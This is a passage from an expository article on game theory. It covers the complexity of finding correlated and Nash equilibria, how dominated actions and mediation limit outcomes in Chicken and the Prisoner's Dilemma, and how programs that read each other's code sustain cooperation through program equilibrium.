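Fast algorithms can find a correlated equilibrium by solving a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations of actions. With n players who have m actions each, there are n × m × (m − 1) equilibrium conditions, or four in Chicken. The same program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The payoff table becomes enormous when there are many players, but Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed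 in 2008 that fast algorithms can still find some correlated equilibrium in many games that have a shorter description, although finding the best one is often intractable.

Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that the probabilities be products of independent strategies. The constraints are then no longer linear, and finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems modeled on following a path. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, uses an enormous network in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program computes any point's neighbors. One point has an arrow out and none in, so a path starts there and must end somewhere. The task is to find an end. A solution always exists, just as a Nash equilibrium does, but the path may be exponentially long, and no one knows a shortcut that always works.

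Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that this holds even for approximate equilibria, if the tolerated error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. This also limits learning, since a rule that quickly brought players that close to a Nash equilibrium in every game would be a fast method for finding approximate equilibria.

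Proving that a problem is PPAD-complete shows how its difficulty relates to that of other problems, without assuming that any of them is hard. The conclusion that no fast method exists also requires the assumption that PPAD contains hard problems, which is partly supported by cryptography. In 2022 Nir Bitansky and colleagues derived it from the assumed difficulty of two standard problems, learning with errors and iterated squaring, and *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several other derivations of this kind.

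Sharper results, which estimate how much time an algorithm needs, rest on stronger assumptions, and one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, and held that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power εn for some constant ε > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with faster algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that their exponent is of the order of n log log n / √log n, which is only slightly smaller than n but eventually falls below εn for every constant ε > 0.

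The proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and neither do the cryptographic arguments. The result that did rely on it concerns approximate Nash equilibria with a high total payoff. In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein showed that finding one in fewer than roughly n^(log n) steps, in a two-player game with n actions per player, would refute the hypothesis. Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, their theorem no longer rules out such an algorithm, but the refutation doesn't provide one.

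A slightly weaker bound probably survives. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time exponential in n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Braverman and colleagues turn a formula of length s into a game whose size has a logarithm of about √s. With this translation, the conjecture still rules out running times of n^((log n)^(1−ε)) on games of size n, so the bound is only slightly weaker in the exponent.

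*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) is easy to confuse with this work because it also assumes an exponential-time hypothesis. Its hypothesis, often called PPAD-ETH, is that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. Rubinstein uses it to prove that it takes about n^(log n) time to find any approximate equilibrium, good or bad, in which no player can gain more than some small fixed amount by deviating. That bound matches the running time of an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta that tries every way of mixing over short lists of actions. Deng and colleagues use the same hypothesis to prove similar hardness for every fixed error below the full range of payoffs, given enough players.

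Deng and colleagues note that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, since its usual statement already allows for savings of this size in the exponent. But one can write the search for an end of the line as a satisfiability problem of about the same length, so a 3-SAT algorithm with an exponent such as n^0.9 would refute PPAD-ETH as well. Deng and colleagues also cite a result that strengthens the case for hardness, OpenAI's proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had relied on that conjecture to show that certain games with many players stay hard even if a small fraction of the players may do badly.

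These hardness results concern finding an equilibrium in large games. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, because it only requires comparing each player's payoff from the proposed strategy with the payoff from each alternative action. Two-by-two games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken can be solved by hand. Computational hardness is therefore a reason to doubt that players in a large market will reach a Nash equilibrium, but the concept can still be used to test whether a given outcome is stable.

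## Which outcomes can neither equilibrium reach?

Correlated equilibrium raises the best equal payoff in Chicken from 14/3 to 5.25, but it adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player would get 3 if both cooperated, but cooperating is strictly dominated, so a rational player would never follow a mediator's recommendation to do it.

### Dominated actions

Suppose that bᵢ strictly dominates aᵢ for player i. In a correlated equilibrium, player i must not gain by playing bᵢ when the mediator recommends aᵢ:

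Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Strict dominance makes every bracket negative, and probabilities are never negative, so no term in the sum is positive. The sum can therefore reach zero only if p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = 0 for every combination of the other players' actions. So aᵢ has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium, and hence in every Nash equilibrium.

Deleting aᵢ leaves a smaller game, and the same distribution is a correlated equilibrium of that game. If another action is now strictly dominated, the proof applies again. Ashlagi and colleagues note that if bᵢ only weakly dominates aᵢ, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better, a correlated equilibrium can still recommend aᵢ, but only together with actions of the other players against which aᵢ and bᵢ do equally well.

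In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the condition on a row player told to cooperate is

−2 × p(both cooperate) − 1 × p(only the row player cooperates) ≥ 0,

so both probabilities are zero. The column player's condition rules out the outcome in which only the column player cooperates. That leaves mutual defection with probability 1.

Coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players commit to following the mediator before hearing a recommendation, gives the same answer, because it allows the same outcomes as correlated equilibrium when each player has two actions. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) states more generally that if one of a player's actions strictly dominates all the others, the player takes it with probability 1 in every coarse correlated equilibrium.

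The rule needs a dominant action, and a game can have a dominated action without having a dominant one. Brandl gives an example in which the column player always gets 0 and the row player gets the following:

| Row player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 3 |

Bottom strictly dominates Middle but not Top, which is better against Left. Suppose the mediator recommends Top and Left with probability 1/2, Middle and Left with probability 1/4, and Middle and Right with probability 1/4. A row player who commits gets 3 on average. Always playing Top or always playing Bottom also gives 3, so committing is optimal, even though the mediator recommends a dominated action half the time. A player who could still back out after hearing "Middle" would play Bottom instead. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) has a similar example,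 with a dominated action recommended a quarter of the time.

Correlated equilibrium also differs from other standards in large part because it rules out dominated actions. Brandl considers rules that assign a set of acceptable distributions to every game, and imposes three main requirements. A distribution acceptable in each of two games must stay acceptable when chance determines which of them is played. Adding an exact copy of an action must make no real difference. And no acceptable distribution may use a strictly dominated action. Given some technical conditions, correlated equilibrium is the only rule that meets all three. Maximizing the players' total payoff, which would select mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, meets every requirement except the one about dominated actions.

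### Why advice, coins and talk do not help

A signal can change what a player does only if the player's best action depends on what the others are likely to do. In Chicken it does depend on this, because a driver should go straight if the other is likely enough to swerve, and swerve otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then pays 3q on average and defecting pays 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, so the gain from defecting is 1 + q. This gain is always at least 1 and grows with q, so a mediator who convinces a player that the other will cooperate only makes defection more attractive.

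A public coin fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when following it would give both players an unusually high average payoff. In Aumann's 1987 version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If a fair coin decided who defects and who cooperates, each player would average 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate would defect, because that gives 1 instead of 0. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who loses the toss swerves, because going straight would cause a crash.

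By talking alone, two players can reach only lotteries over Nash equilibria, and the only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, point out that if both players know the payoffs, even a mediator who takes part at every stage of a long exchange can produce only correlated equilibria. In this game, that again leaves only mutual defection.

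### What both definitions hold fixed

The case for defecting never compares the 3 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, because it assumes that the other player would act the same way whatever this player did. The definition of Nash equilibrium makes that assumption:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Player i's strategy changes from sᵢ to rᵢ, while s₋ᵢ, the strategies of everyone else, is the same on both sides. Correlated equilibrium makes the assumption too, as one can see by splitting its condition into two sums:

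Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

On the right, player i plays bᵢ instead of aᵢ, but the weights are still p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) because the other players keep following the recommendations that the mediator drew together with aᵢ.

Correlating the prisoners' actions does not make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and tells both prisoners to cooperate on heads and both to defect on tails. If they obey, their actions always match, and a prisoner told to cooperate knows that the other will cooperate too. But their actions match because of the recommendations, so a prisoner who defects after hearing "cooperate" does not change what the other was told, and gets 5.

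Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players "opaque" when a change in one player's strategy has no effect on the strategies of the others. They study players who are not opaque and who may believe that switching would lead the others to switch too. In their version of the best-response condition, the right-hand side uses what player i expects the others to do after the switch:

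uᵢ(σᵢ, μ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, μ′₋ᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the player's current strategy, σᵢ′ is an alternative, and μ₋ᵢ and μ′₋ᵢ are the player's beliefs about the others when playing each strategy. If the two beliefs are the same, this is the ordinary condition.

Their example is a pair of firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued is very costly. Each firm's board discusses the decision in private, but word may leak, and a firm that learns of a coming lawsuit will sue as well. Each firm therefore does not sue if the probability of a leak times the cost of being sued exceeds the gain from suing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, if a plan to defect leaks with probability ε and the other player then defects, the average payoff from defecting is 5(1 − ε) + ε = 5 − 4ε. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating when ε is at least 1/2.

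When other players may react in any way, ordinary dominance is no longer a reason to reject an action. Halpern and Pass instead use a much stricter criterion, minimax dominance, which rejects an action only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation is not rejected, because its payoff can be as high as 3 and the payoff from defection can be as low as 1.

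Passing the test means only that some beliefs about the other player's reaction would justify cooperating, not that cooperating is a good choice. The equilibrium concept in *Translucent Players* (2014) is permissive in the same way. It allows some cooperation in social dilemmas, but it requires only that suitable beliefs exist. If two prisoners choose in separate rooms and nothing leaks, a belief that defecting would make the other defect is wrong, and the ordinary comparison is the right one. To change the result, something has to connect one player's choice to the other's. Plain talk does not, but *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) shows that talk enlarges the set of equilibrium outcomes if it reveals the players' strategies. Programs that read each other create the same kind of connection.

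### How much the players lose

Ashlagi and colleagues define welfare as the sum of all players' expected payoffs and measure the loss with two ratios. The mediation value is the highest welfare in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. It measures how much the players can gain from a mediator who can only recommend actions. The enforcement value is the highest welfare in any outcome divided by the highest in any correlated equilibrium. It measures how much more the players could gain if someone could dictate their actions.

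| | Best Nash total | Best correlated total | Best possible total | Mediation value | Enforcement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 28/3 | 10.5 | 12 | 9/8 | 8/7 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium has the highest total payoff of any Nash equilibrium, exceeding the pure equilibria's total of 9 despite the risk of a crash.

Both ratios require nonnegative payoffs and depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes nobody's incentives, but it lowers the enforcement value from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. The ratios are therefore most meaningful when zero has a natural interpretation, such as earning nothing.

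For games with costs, the ratios are inverted. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013), for instance, divides the lowest cost in a Nash equilibrium by the lowest cost that a mediator can achieve. Results about costs don't carry over to payoffs, because converting one into the other shifts the scale as well as reversing it. In congestion games, for example, people choose among shared facilities such as roads, and the result depends on how many choose the same one. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that, in a class of congestion games with linear costs, the best Nash equilibrium costs at most 1.6 times the minimum, but Ashlagi and colleagues found that the corresponding ratio for payoffs has no upper limit.

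### How large the ratios can get

In games with two players and two actions each, the mediation value is never above 4/3. Chicken helps to explain why. Its best correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium with the crash removed. The crash has probability 1/9 in the mixed equilibrium, and dividing the other three probabilities by 8/9 gives 1/2 for the double swerve and 1/4 for each lone swerve. Since both players get zero in a crash, their total expected payoff rises by the same factor as these probabilities, 9/8.

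The proof by Ashlagi and colleagues generalizes this. In a two-by-two game, a mediator can raise welfare only by removing one outcome from a mixed Nash equilibrium and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. If the mixed equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium, the outcome worth removing has probability at most 1/4, so welfare can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. A longer calculation gives the same limit when a pure equilibrium is best.

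Some games come arbitrarily close to the limit. In one example, the two pure equilibria pay (x, 1) and (1, x), a third outcome pays each player x − 1, and the fourth pays nothing. The highest total payoff in a Nash equilibrium is x + 1. A mediator who chooses among the first three outcomes with equal probability achieves an expected total of 4x/3. The mediation value is 10/9 when x is 5 and about 1.32 when x is 100.

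One extra action for one player, or a third player, removes the limit. Ashlagi and colleagues give a three-player game in which every Nash equilibrium pays zero to everyone, although a mediator can do better. Player 1 chooses up or down, player 2 left or right, and player 3 near or far:

| Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 | Left, near | Right, near | Left, far | Right, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
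| **Down** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

The mediator tosses a coin to send players 2 and 3 to either "right, near" or "left, far", and tosses another to tell player 1 to go up or down. Player 1 doesn't learn how the first coin landed. Player 1 gets either 2 or 4 from going up and either 1 or 5 from going down, so both average 3 and player 1 is willing to follow the second coin. Players 2 and 3 also can't gain by disobeying, and the three together average 4.25. The plan would fail if player 1 could see the first coin. For example, player 1 would always go down after "left, far", so player 2 would switch to right and get 3 instead of 0.

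The enforcement value has no upper limit even in two-by-two games, as a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas proves. Let mutual defection give each player 1 and mutual cooperation give each player x, where x is greater than 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets x + 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, so it strictly dominates, and the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2. Mutual cooperation has a total of 2x, so the enforcement value is x, which can be arbitrarily large. When x is 1,000, two rational players each get 1 instead of the 1,000 they would get from mutual cooperation.

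Large losses can also arise when no action is even weakly dominant. In another example from Ashlagi and colleagues, three drivers choose between two roads. The main road gives a driver 1/ε² if alone, 4 if two share it, and 4 − ε if all three do. The side road gives a driver 4 + ε if alone and nothing if shared. When ε is 0.0001, the best total in a Nash equilibrium is below 13. The best total in a correlated equilibrium is between 100 and 10,000, so a mediator helps a lot. But the best possible total is 100 million, which requires two drivers to share the side road and get nothing, when either could get 4 by moving to the main road.

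## How can programs that read each other get past that limit?

Both equilibrium definitions assume that a prisoner who switches from cooperating to defecting leaves the other prisoner's action unchanged. This assumption can fail when players act through programs. Suppose each player gives a program to a referee, who shows every program the text of the others and then carries out the actions they output. If one player submits a different program, the other programs read different text and may output different actions.

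### The program game

Call the original game, in which players pick actions directly, the base game. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and outputs an action. The outputs together fix the payoffs, just as directly chosen actions would. Suppose two players submit programs P₁ and P₂, and write P₁(P₂) for the action that P₁ outputs after reading P₂. Player 1's payoff is then

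U₁(P₁, P₂) = u₁(P₁(P₂), P₂(P₁)).

The players choose their programs simultaneously, so Player 1 doesn't see P₂ before choosing P₁, although P₁ will receive the text of P₂ as input.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) with an example about disk space. Two programmers use the same computer, and each decides whether to share some private disk space with the public. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best when only the other shares, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A program can contain a single instruction, either to share or not to share, but it can also make its action depend on the other program's text. Some later work, such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*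 (2025), calls program games open-source games.

The payoffs are well defined only if every program produces an output whatever it reads. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so its programs always finish. Anyone who submits a faulty program gets a very low payoff.

Players can still play the base game by submitting constant programs, which ignore their input and always output the same action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when players submit the corresponding constant programs. If the other player's program is constant, a player who submits a different program can change only their own action, and no such change is profitable in a Nash equilibrium. The program game may also have equilibria that the base game lacks.

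### Cooperating only with a copy

A program can make cooperation stable by cooperating if the other program's text is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. The table gives the payoffs when each player chooses between this identical-copy program, one that always cooperates, and one that always defects.

| | Other: identical-copy | Other: always cooperate | Other: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
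| **Identical-copy** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players submit the identical-copy program, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who switches to "always defect" gets 1, because the texts no longer match and the other program defects too. A player who switches to "always cooperate" gets 0. Switching to any program not in the table also breaks the match, so the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

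Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Against "always defect", the identical-copy program gets 1, the same as defecting, and "always cooperate" gets 0. A player in this equilibrium loses nothing by switching to the identical-copy program, but gains only if the other player switches too. The other seven cells of the table are not equilibria, because in each at least one player would gain by changing programs. For example, a player who always defects against the identical-copy program gets 1, but could get 3 by submitting a copy of it.

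In this small table, the identical-copy program always does at least as well as "always defect", but that is not true against every possible opponent. Against a program that cooperates only with "always defect", for example, "always defect" would get 5 and the identical-copy program only 1.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (J. V. Howard, 1988) compares the two programs in an imaginary tournament. Ten players, five with each program, all play one another once. With the payoffs used here, a player who always defects gets 1 in each of nine games, or 9 in total. A player with the identical-copy program gets 3 in each of four games against copies and 1 in each of five games against defectors, or 17 in total.

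### What a deviation changes

The three kinds of equilibrium differ in what the other players do after a deviation. In the last row of the table below, i and j are the two players, and Qᵢ is any program that player i might submit instead of Pᵢ.

| Equilibrium | Player i does not gain by deviating if | What the others do after the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ) | The same as before, s₋ᵢ |
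| **Correlated** | Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | The same as before, a₋ᵢ with the same probabilities |
| **Program** | uᵢ(Pᵢ(Pⱼ), Pⱼ(Pᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Qᵢ(Pⱼ), Pⱼ(Qᵢ)) | Pⱼ(Qᵢ), which may differ from Pⱼ(Pᵢ) |

The program Pⱼ is the same on both sides of the last inequality, because player j does not react to the deviation by choosing a new program. But Pⱼ reads Pᵢ on the left and Qᵢ on the right, so its output can change.

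Suppose that Pⱼ outputs an agreed action when it reads Pᵢ. When it reads anything else, it outputs mⱼ, the strategy that holds player i to the minimax value vᵢ. The right-hand side is then uᵢ(Qᵢ(Pⱼ), mⱼ). By the definition of the minimax value, this is at most vᵢ, whatever Qᵢ is. Player i therefore has no reason to deviate if

agreed payoff to player i ≥ vᵢ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fails the Nash test because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. It passes the new test because a deviator now faces defection and gets at most 1. Since no deviator can get the temptation payoff of 5, raising that payoff to 500 would leave the equilibrium intact.

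Economists call an outcome individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax value. Whether such an outcome is stable depends on the programs that produce it. Two programs that always cooperate produce the same actions as two programs that cooperate only with identical copies of themselves. But with the first pair, either player could gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would still cooperate.

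In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) make the same comparison with correlated equilibrium. A player who has received a mediator's message can no longer affect what the others do, but a player who changes a commitment may change the others' actions if their commitments depend on it.

Players can also make these commitments by hiring people instead of submitting software. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can cooperate, be aggressive, or hire a flexible or tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer corresponds to submitting the identical-copy program, and hiring a tough one has the same payoffs as being aggressive in person. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers,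 because a spouse who did anything else would face an aggressive lawyer. This requires only that the lawyers can recognize each other's type and that the spouses can't override them.

### Why the condition is on the program and not the action

A more obvious way to write "I will cooperate if you will" would be to make each player's action depend on the other's. Kalai and colleagues use an example of two shops to show how this can go wrong. Each shop advertises an item at $500 and promises to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If the promise refers to the price the competitor ends up charging, each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible.

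The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem. If both players commit to matching the other's action, they might both cooperate or both defect, and the commitments don't determine which. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

The solution is to let each commitment depend on the other commitment instead of on the action that results from it. The shops could promise to undercut the price printed in the competitor's advertisement. Both advertisements print $500, so both shops charge $450. Likewise, the identical-copy program only compares two texts, so it doesn't need to work out what the other program will output. Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent before choosing an action. If two programs did this, each would have to simulate the other's simulation, and neither would finish.

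Nigel Howard dealt with the circularity differently in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*, by arranging conditional strategies in levels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the scheme as a series of levels, the lowest of which is the ordinary game. One level up, the column player chooses one of four rules for responding to the row player's action: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. Cooperation is not yet an equilibrium, because a column player facing a cooperator would rather always defect.

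At the next level, the row player chooses a rule for responding to the column player's rule. With four rules to respond to and two possible responses to each, there are 2⁴ = 16 options. Cooperation can now be an equilibrium, in which the column player imitates and the row player cooperates only with an imitator. If the row player defected, the imitator would defect too, and the row player would get 1. If the column player chose another rule, the row player would defect, and the column player would get at most 1.

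The levels go on forever because k strategies allow 2ᵏ rules for responding to them, so no level can contain every rule for responding to its own strategies. One more step gives the column player 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. The encyclopedia also raises the question of how the players would settle on a level and who would be the imitator. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why the model found few applications.

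A program is a finite text, and any program can read any other, including a copy of itself, so programs do not need levels. This is possible because the programs do not have to cover every conceivable rule for responding to one another.

### How a program can recognize its own text

The identical-copy program has to compare its opponent's text with its own, which seems to require a complete copy of itself. It can't simply contain one, because the copy would be as long as the whole program, leaving no room for the instructions that use it.

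Howard's solution is a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted passage and then repeats that passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. The quotation is shorter than the whole program, but the program can check all of the other text by using the quotation twice, once for each half.

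Howard also wrote a working version in the programming language BASIC. It has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and a final line that marks the end. The program first compares its stored lines with the opponent's instructions. It then adds the word "DATA" to each stored line and compares the results with the opponent's stored lines. If it finds any difference, even an extra space, it reports that the opponent is a different program.

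The trick also works in languages other than BASIC. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, cites the general result behind it, Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which lets one write a program as though it had access to its own text. Tennenholtz's language makes the trick unnecessary by providing a variable that stands for the program's own text. Tennenholtz traces this to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare.

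Several people came up with the identical-copy program independently. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, using the mathematics of computable functions. Howard learned of that paper only when the 1988 article was about to go to print. Howard started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. Howard replaced the assumption of rationality with the assumption that each player has access to the other's program, so that a program could check whether the two were alike. The idea of players who can inspect each other came from Ken Binmore, who nevertheless regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

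In 1998, the economist Ariel Rubinstein extended the result to other two-player games in which each player has an action that can punish the other. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper named the concept and gave a construction for any number of players.

### A construction for any number of players

Tennenholtz's players agree on a strategy fᵢ for each player i. They also agree on a punishment for each possible deviator k, which consists of a strategy m(k, j) for every other player j. Together, these strategies hold player k to the minimax value vₖ. All players submit the same text, which stores the agreed strategies and the punishments and gives these instructions:

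1. Compare each other player's program with this one, in order. If player k's program differs, play this player's part in the punishment for k, and stop.
2. If all the programs match, play this player's part in the agreed plan.

Each program can also look up the number of the player who submitted it, so identical texts can produce different actions.

If everyone submits this text, all the comparisons succeed and each player i plays fᵢ. If a single player k submits anything else, every other program finds one mismatch, at player k, and plays its part in the punishment for k. Player k then gets at most their minimax value, vₖ, whatever the new program does. So if the agreed plan gives every player at least their minimax value, nobody gains by deviating alone, so the programs are in equilibrium. Tennenholtz concludes that program equilibria can produce exactly the individually rational payoffs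 that players can reach with independent mixed strategies.

The three-player game from Ashlagi and colleagues shows how the construction works. The highest total in the game is 8, compared with an average of 4.25 under the mediator's plan, and it comes from "up, left, far", which pays 4, 4 and 0. Without programs this outcome is unstable, because player 1 can go down and get 5. The following text makes it a program equilibrium:

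| What the program finds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Most a deviator can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All texts match** | Up | Left | Far | – |
| **Player 1's text differs** | – | Left | Near | 0 |
| **Player 2's text differs** | Up | – | Near | 0 |
| **Player 3's text differs** | Up | Left | – | 0 |

If player 1 submits a program that goes down, player 3's program switches from far to near and player 1 gets 0 instead of 5. Player 3 gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to deviate, but also no reason to take part.

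Some punishments have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, the only way to hold an opponent to the minimax value of 0 is to play each move with probability 1/3. If a program's text specified its move, a deviator's program could read it and win. Tennenholtz avoids this by having programs output probabilities. The move is drawn afterward, so a deviator's program can read the probabilities but not the result. Kalai and colleagues use devices that output definite actions, so their players randomize when choosing a device instead. Their model then has to prevent the opponent's device from responding to that choice.

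The equilibrium protects only against deviations by a single player. If two players change their programs together, the other programs punish whichever mismatch they find first, and the pair might gain.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, compare the construction with trigger strategies, which cooperate in a repeated game until someone deviates and then punish the deviator in later rounds. Folk theorems show that such threats can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff when play continues indefinitely. In a game played once, programs can instead detect a deviation in another program's submitted text and punish it in the same round.

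### Both drivers swerve in Chicken

In Chicken, the drivers can agree that both will swerve, with going straight as the punishment. Each driver submits a program that swerves if the other program is identical and goes straight otherwise. The texts match, so both drivers swerve and each gets 6.

A driver who submits any other program faces an opponent who goes straight, and so gets at most the minimax value of 2. The payoff of 6 is also higher than the 5.25 from the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator must sometimes tell only one driver to swerve. The programs go straight only if someone deviates.

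Carrying out the threat can leave the driver who made it worse off. If one driver submits "always go straight", the identical-copy program goes straight too, and both drivers get 0. A person at the wheel would rather swerve and get 2, so a promise to go straight might not be believable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention, which can change when the time comes to act, from the conditional strategy used here, which is an algorithm that settles the action in advance. The driver who submitted the program therefore can't decide to swerve later.

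## Exactly which outcomes can programs reach, and when do they add nothing?

In Chicken, programs can get each driver 6, while a mediator who only recommends actions can get each of them no more than 5.25. But programs can miss outcomes that a mediator reaches easily if their only random numbers come from each program's own private coin tosses. In some games, no program improves on ordinary play.

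### What no equilibrium can take away

A player's guarantee is the highest expected payoff they can secure whatever the others do, using a mixed strategy if necessary. In rock-paper-scissors the guarantee is 0, and securing it takes an even mix of all three moves, since any single move could lose every time. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the guarantee is also the lowest expected payoff that opponents can hold the player to if they coordinate their random choices. A single opponent has nobody to coordinate with, so in two-player games the guarantee equals the minimax value, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Chicken.

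Every correlated equilibrium gives each player at least their guarantee. To see why, fix a player i and an alternative action bᵢ. For each action the mediator might recommend, player i must do at least as well by obeying as by playing bᵢ. Adding up these conditions over all recommendations gives

Σ p(a) × uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) × uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. It holds for every bᵢ, so it still holds if one averages the right-hand side over the actions bᵢ, using the probabilities in player i's safest mixed strategy. The right-hand side is then what the safest strategy earns against the others' equilibrium behavior. That can't be less than what it earns in the worst case, so the left-hand side, player i's equilibrium payoff, is at least the guarantee.

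The result is a chain of four sets, each containing the one before it:

Nash equilibria ⊆ correlated equilibria ⊆ coarse correlated equilibria ⊆ individually rational correlated outcomes.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg define the last set as all distributions over joint actions that give each player at least their guarantee, with no other condition on incentives.

In rock-paper-scissors, the first two sets contain only the equilibrium in which both players mix evenly and independently. Coarse correlated equilibrium adds others, such as an even lottery over the three ties. The last set also includes a coin toss between "rock against paper" and "paper against rock", which gives each player 0 on average. This is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who always chose paper would win half the time and tie the other half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first three sets contain only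 mutual defection, while the fourth also contains mutual cooperation.

Because programs can punish a deviation, the outcomes they reach don't need to satisfy the conditions that define the first three sets. But programs can't reach outcomes outside the fourth set, at least if any player can submit a program that ignores the others and plays the safest mixed strategy. The remaining question is how much of the fourth set they can reach.

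### The limits of private coins

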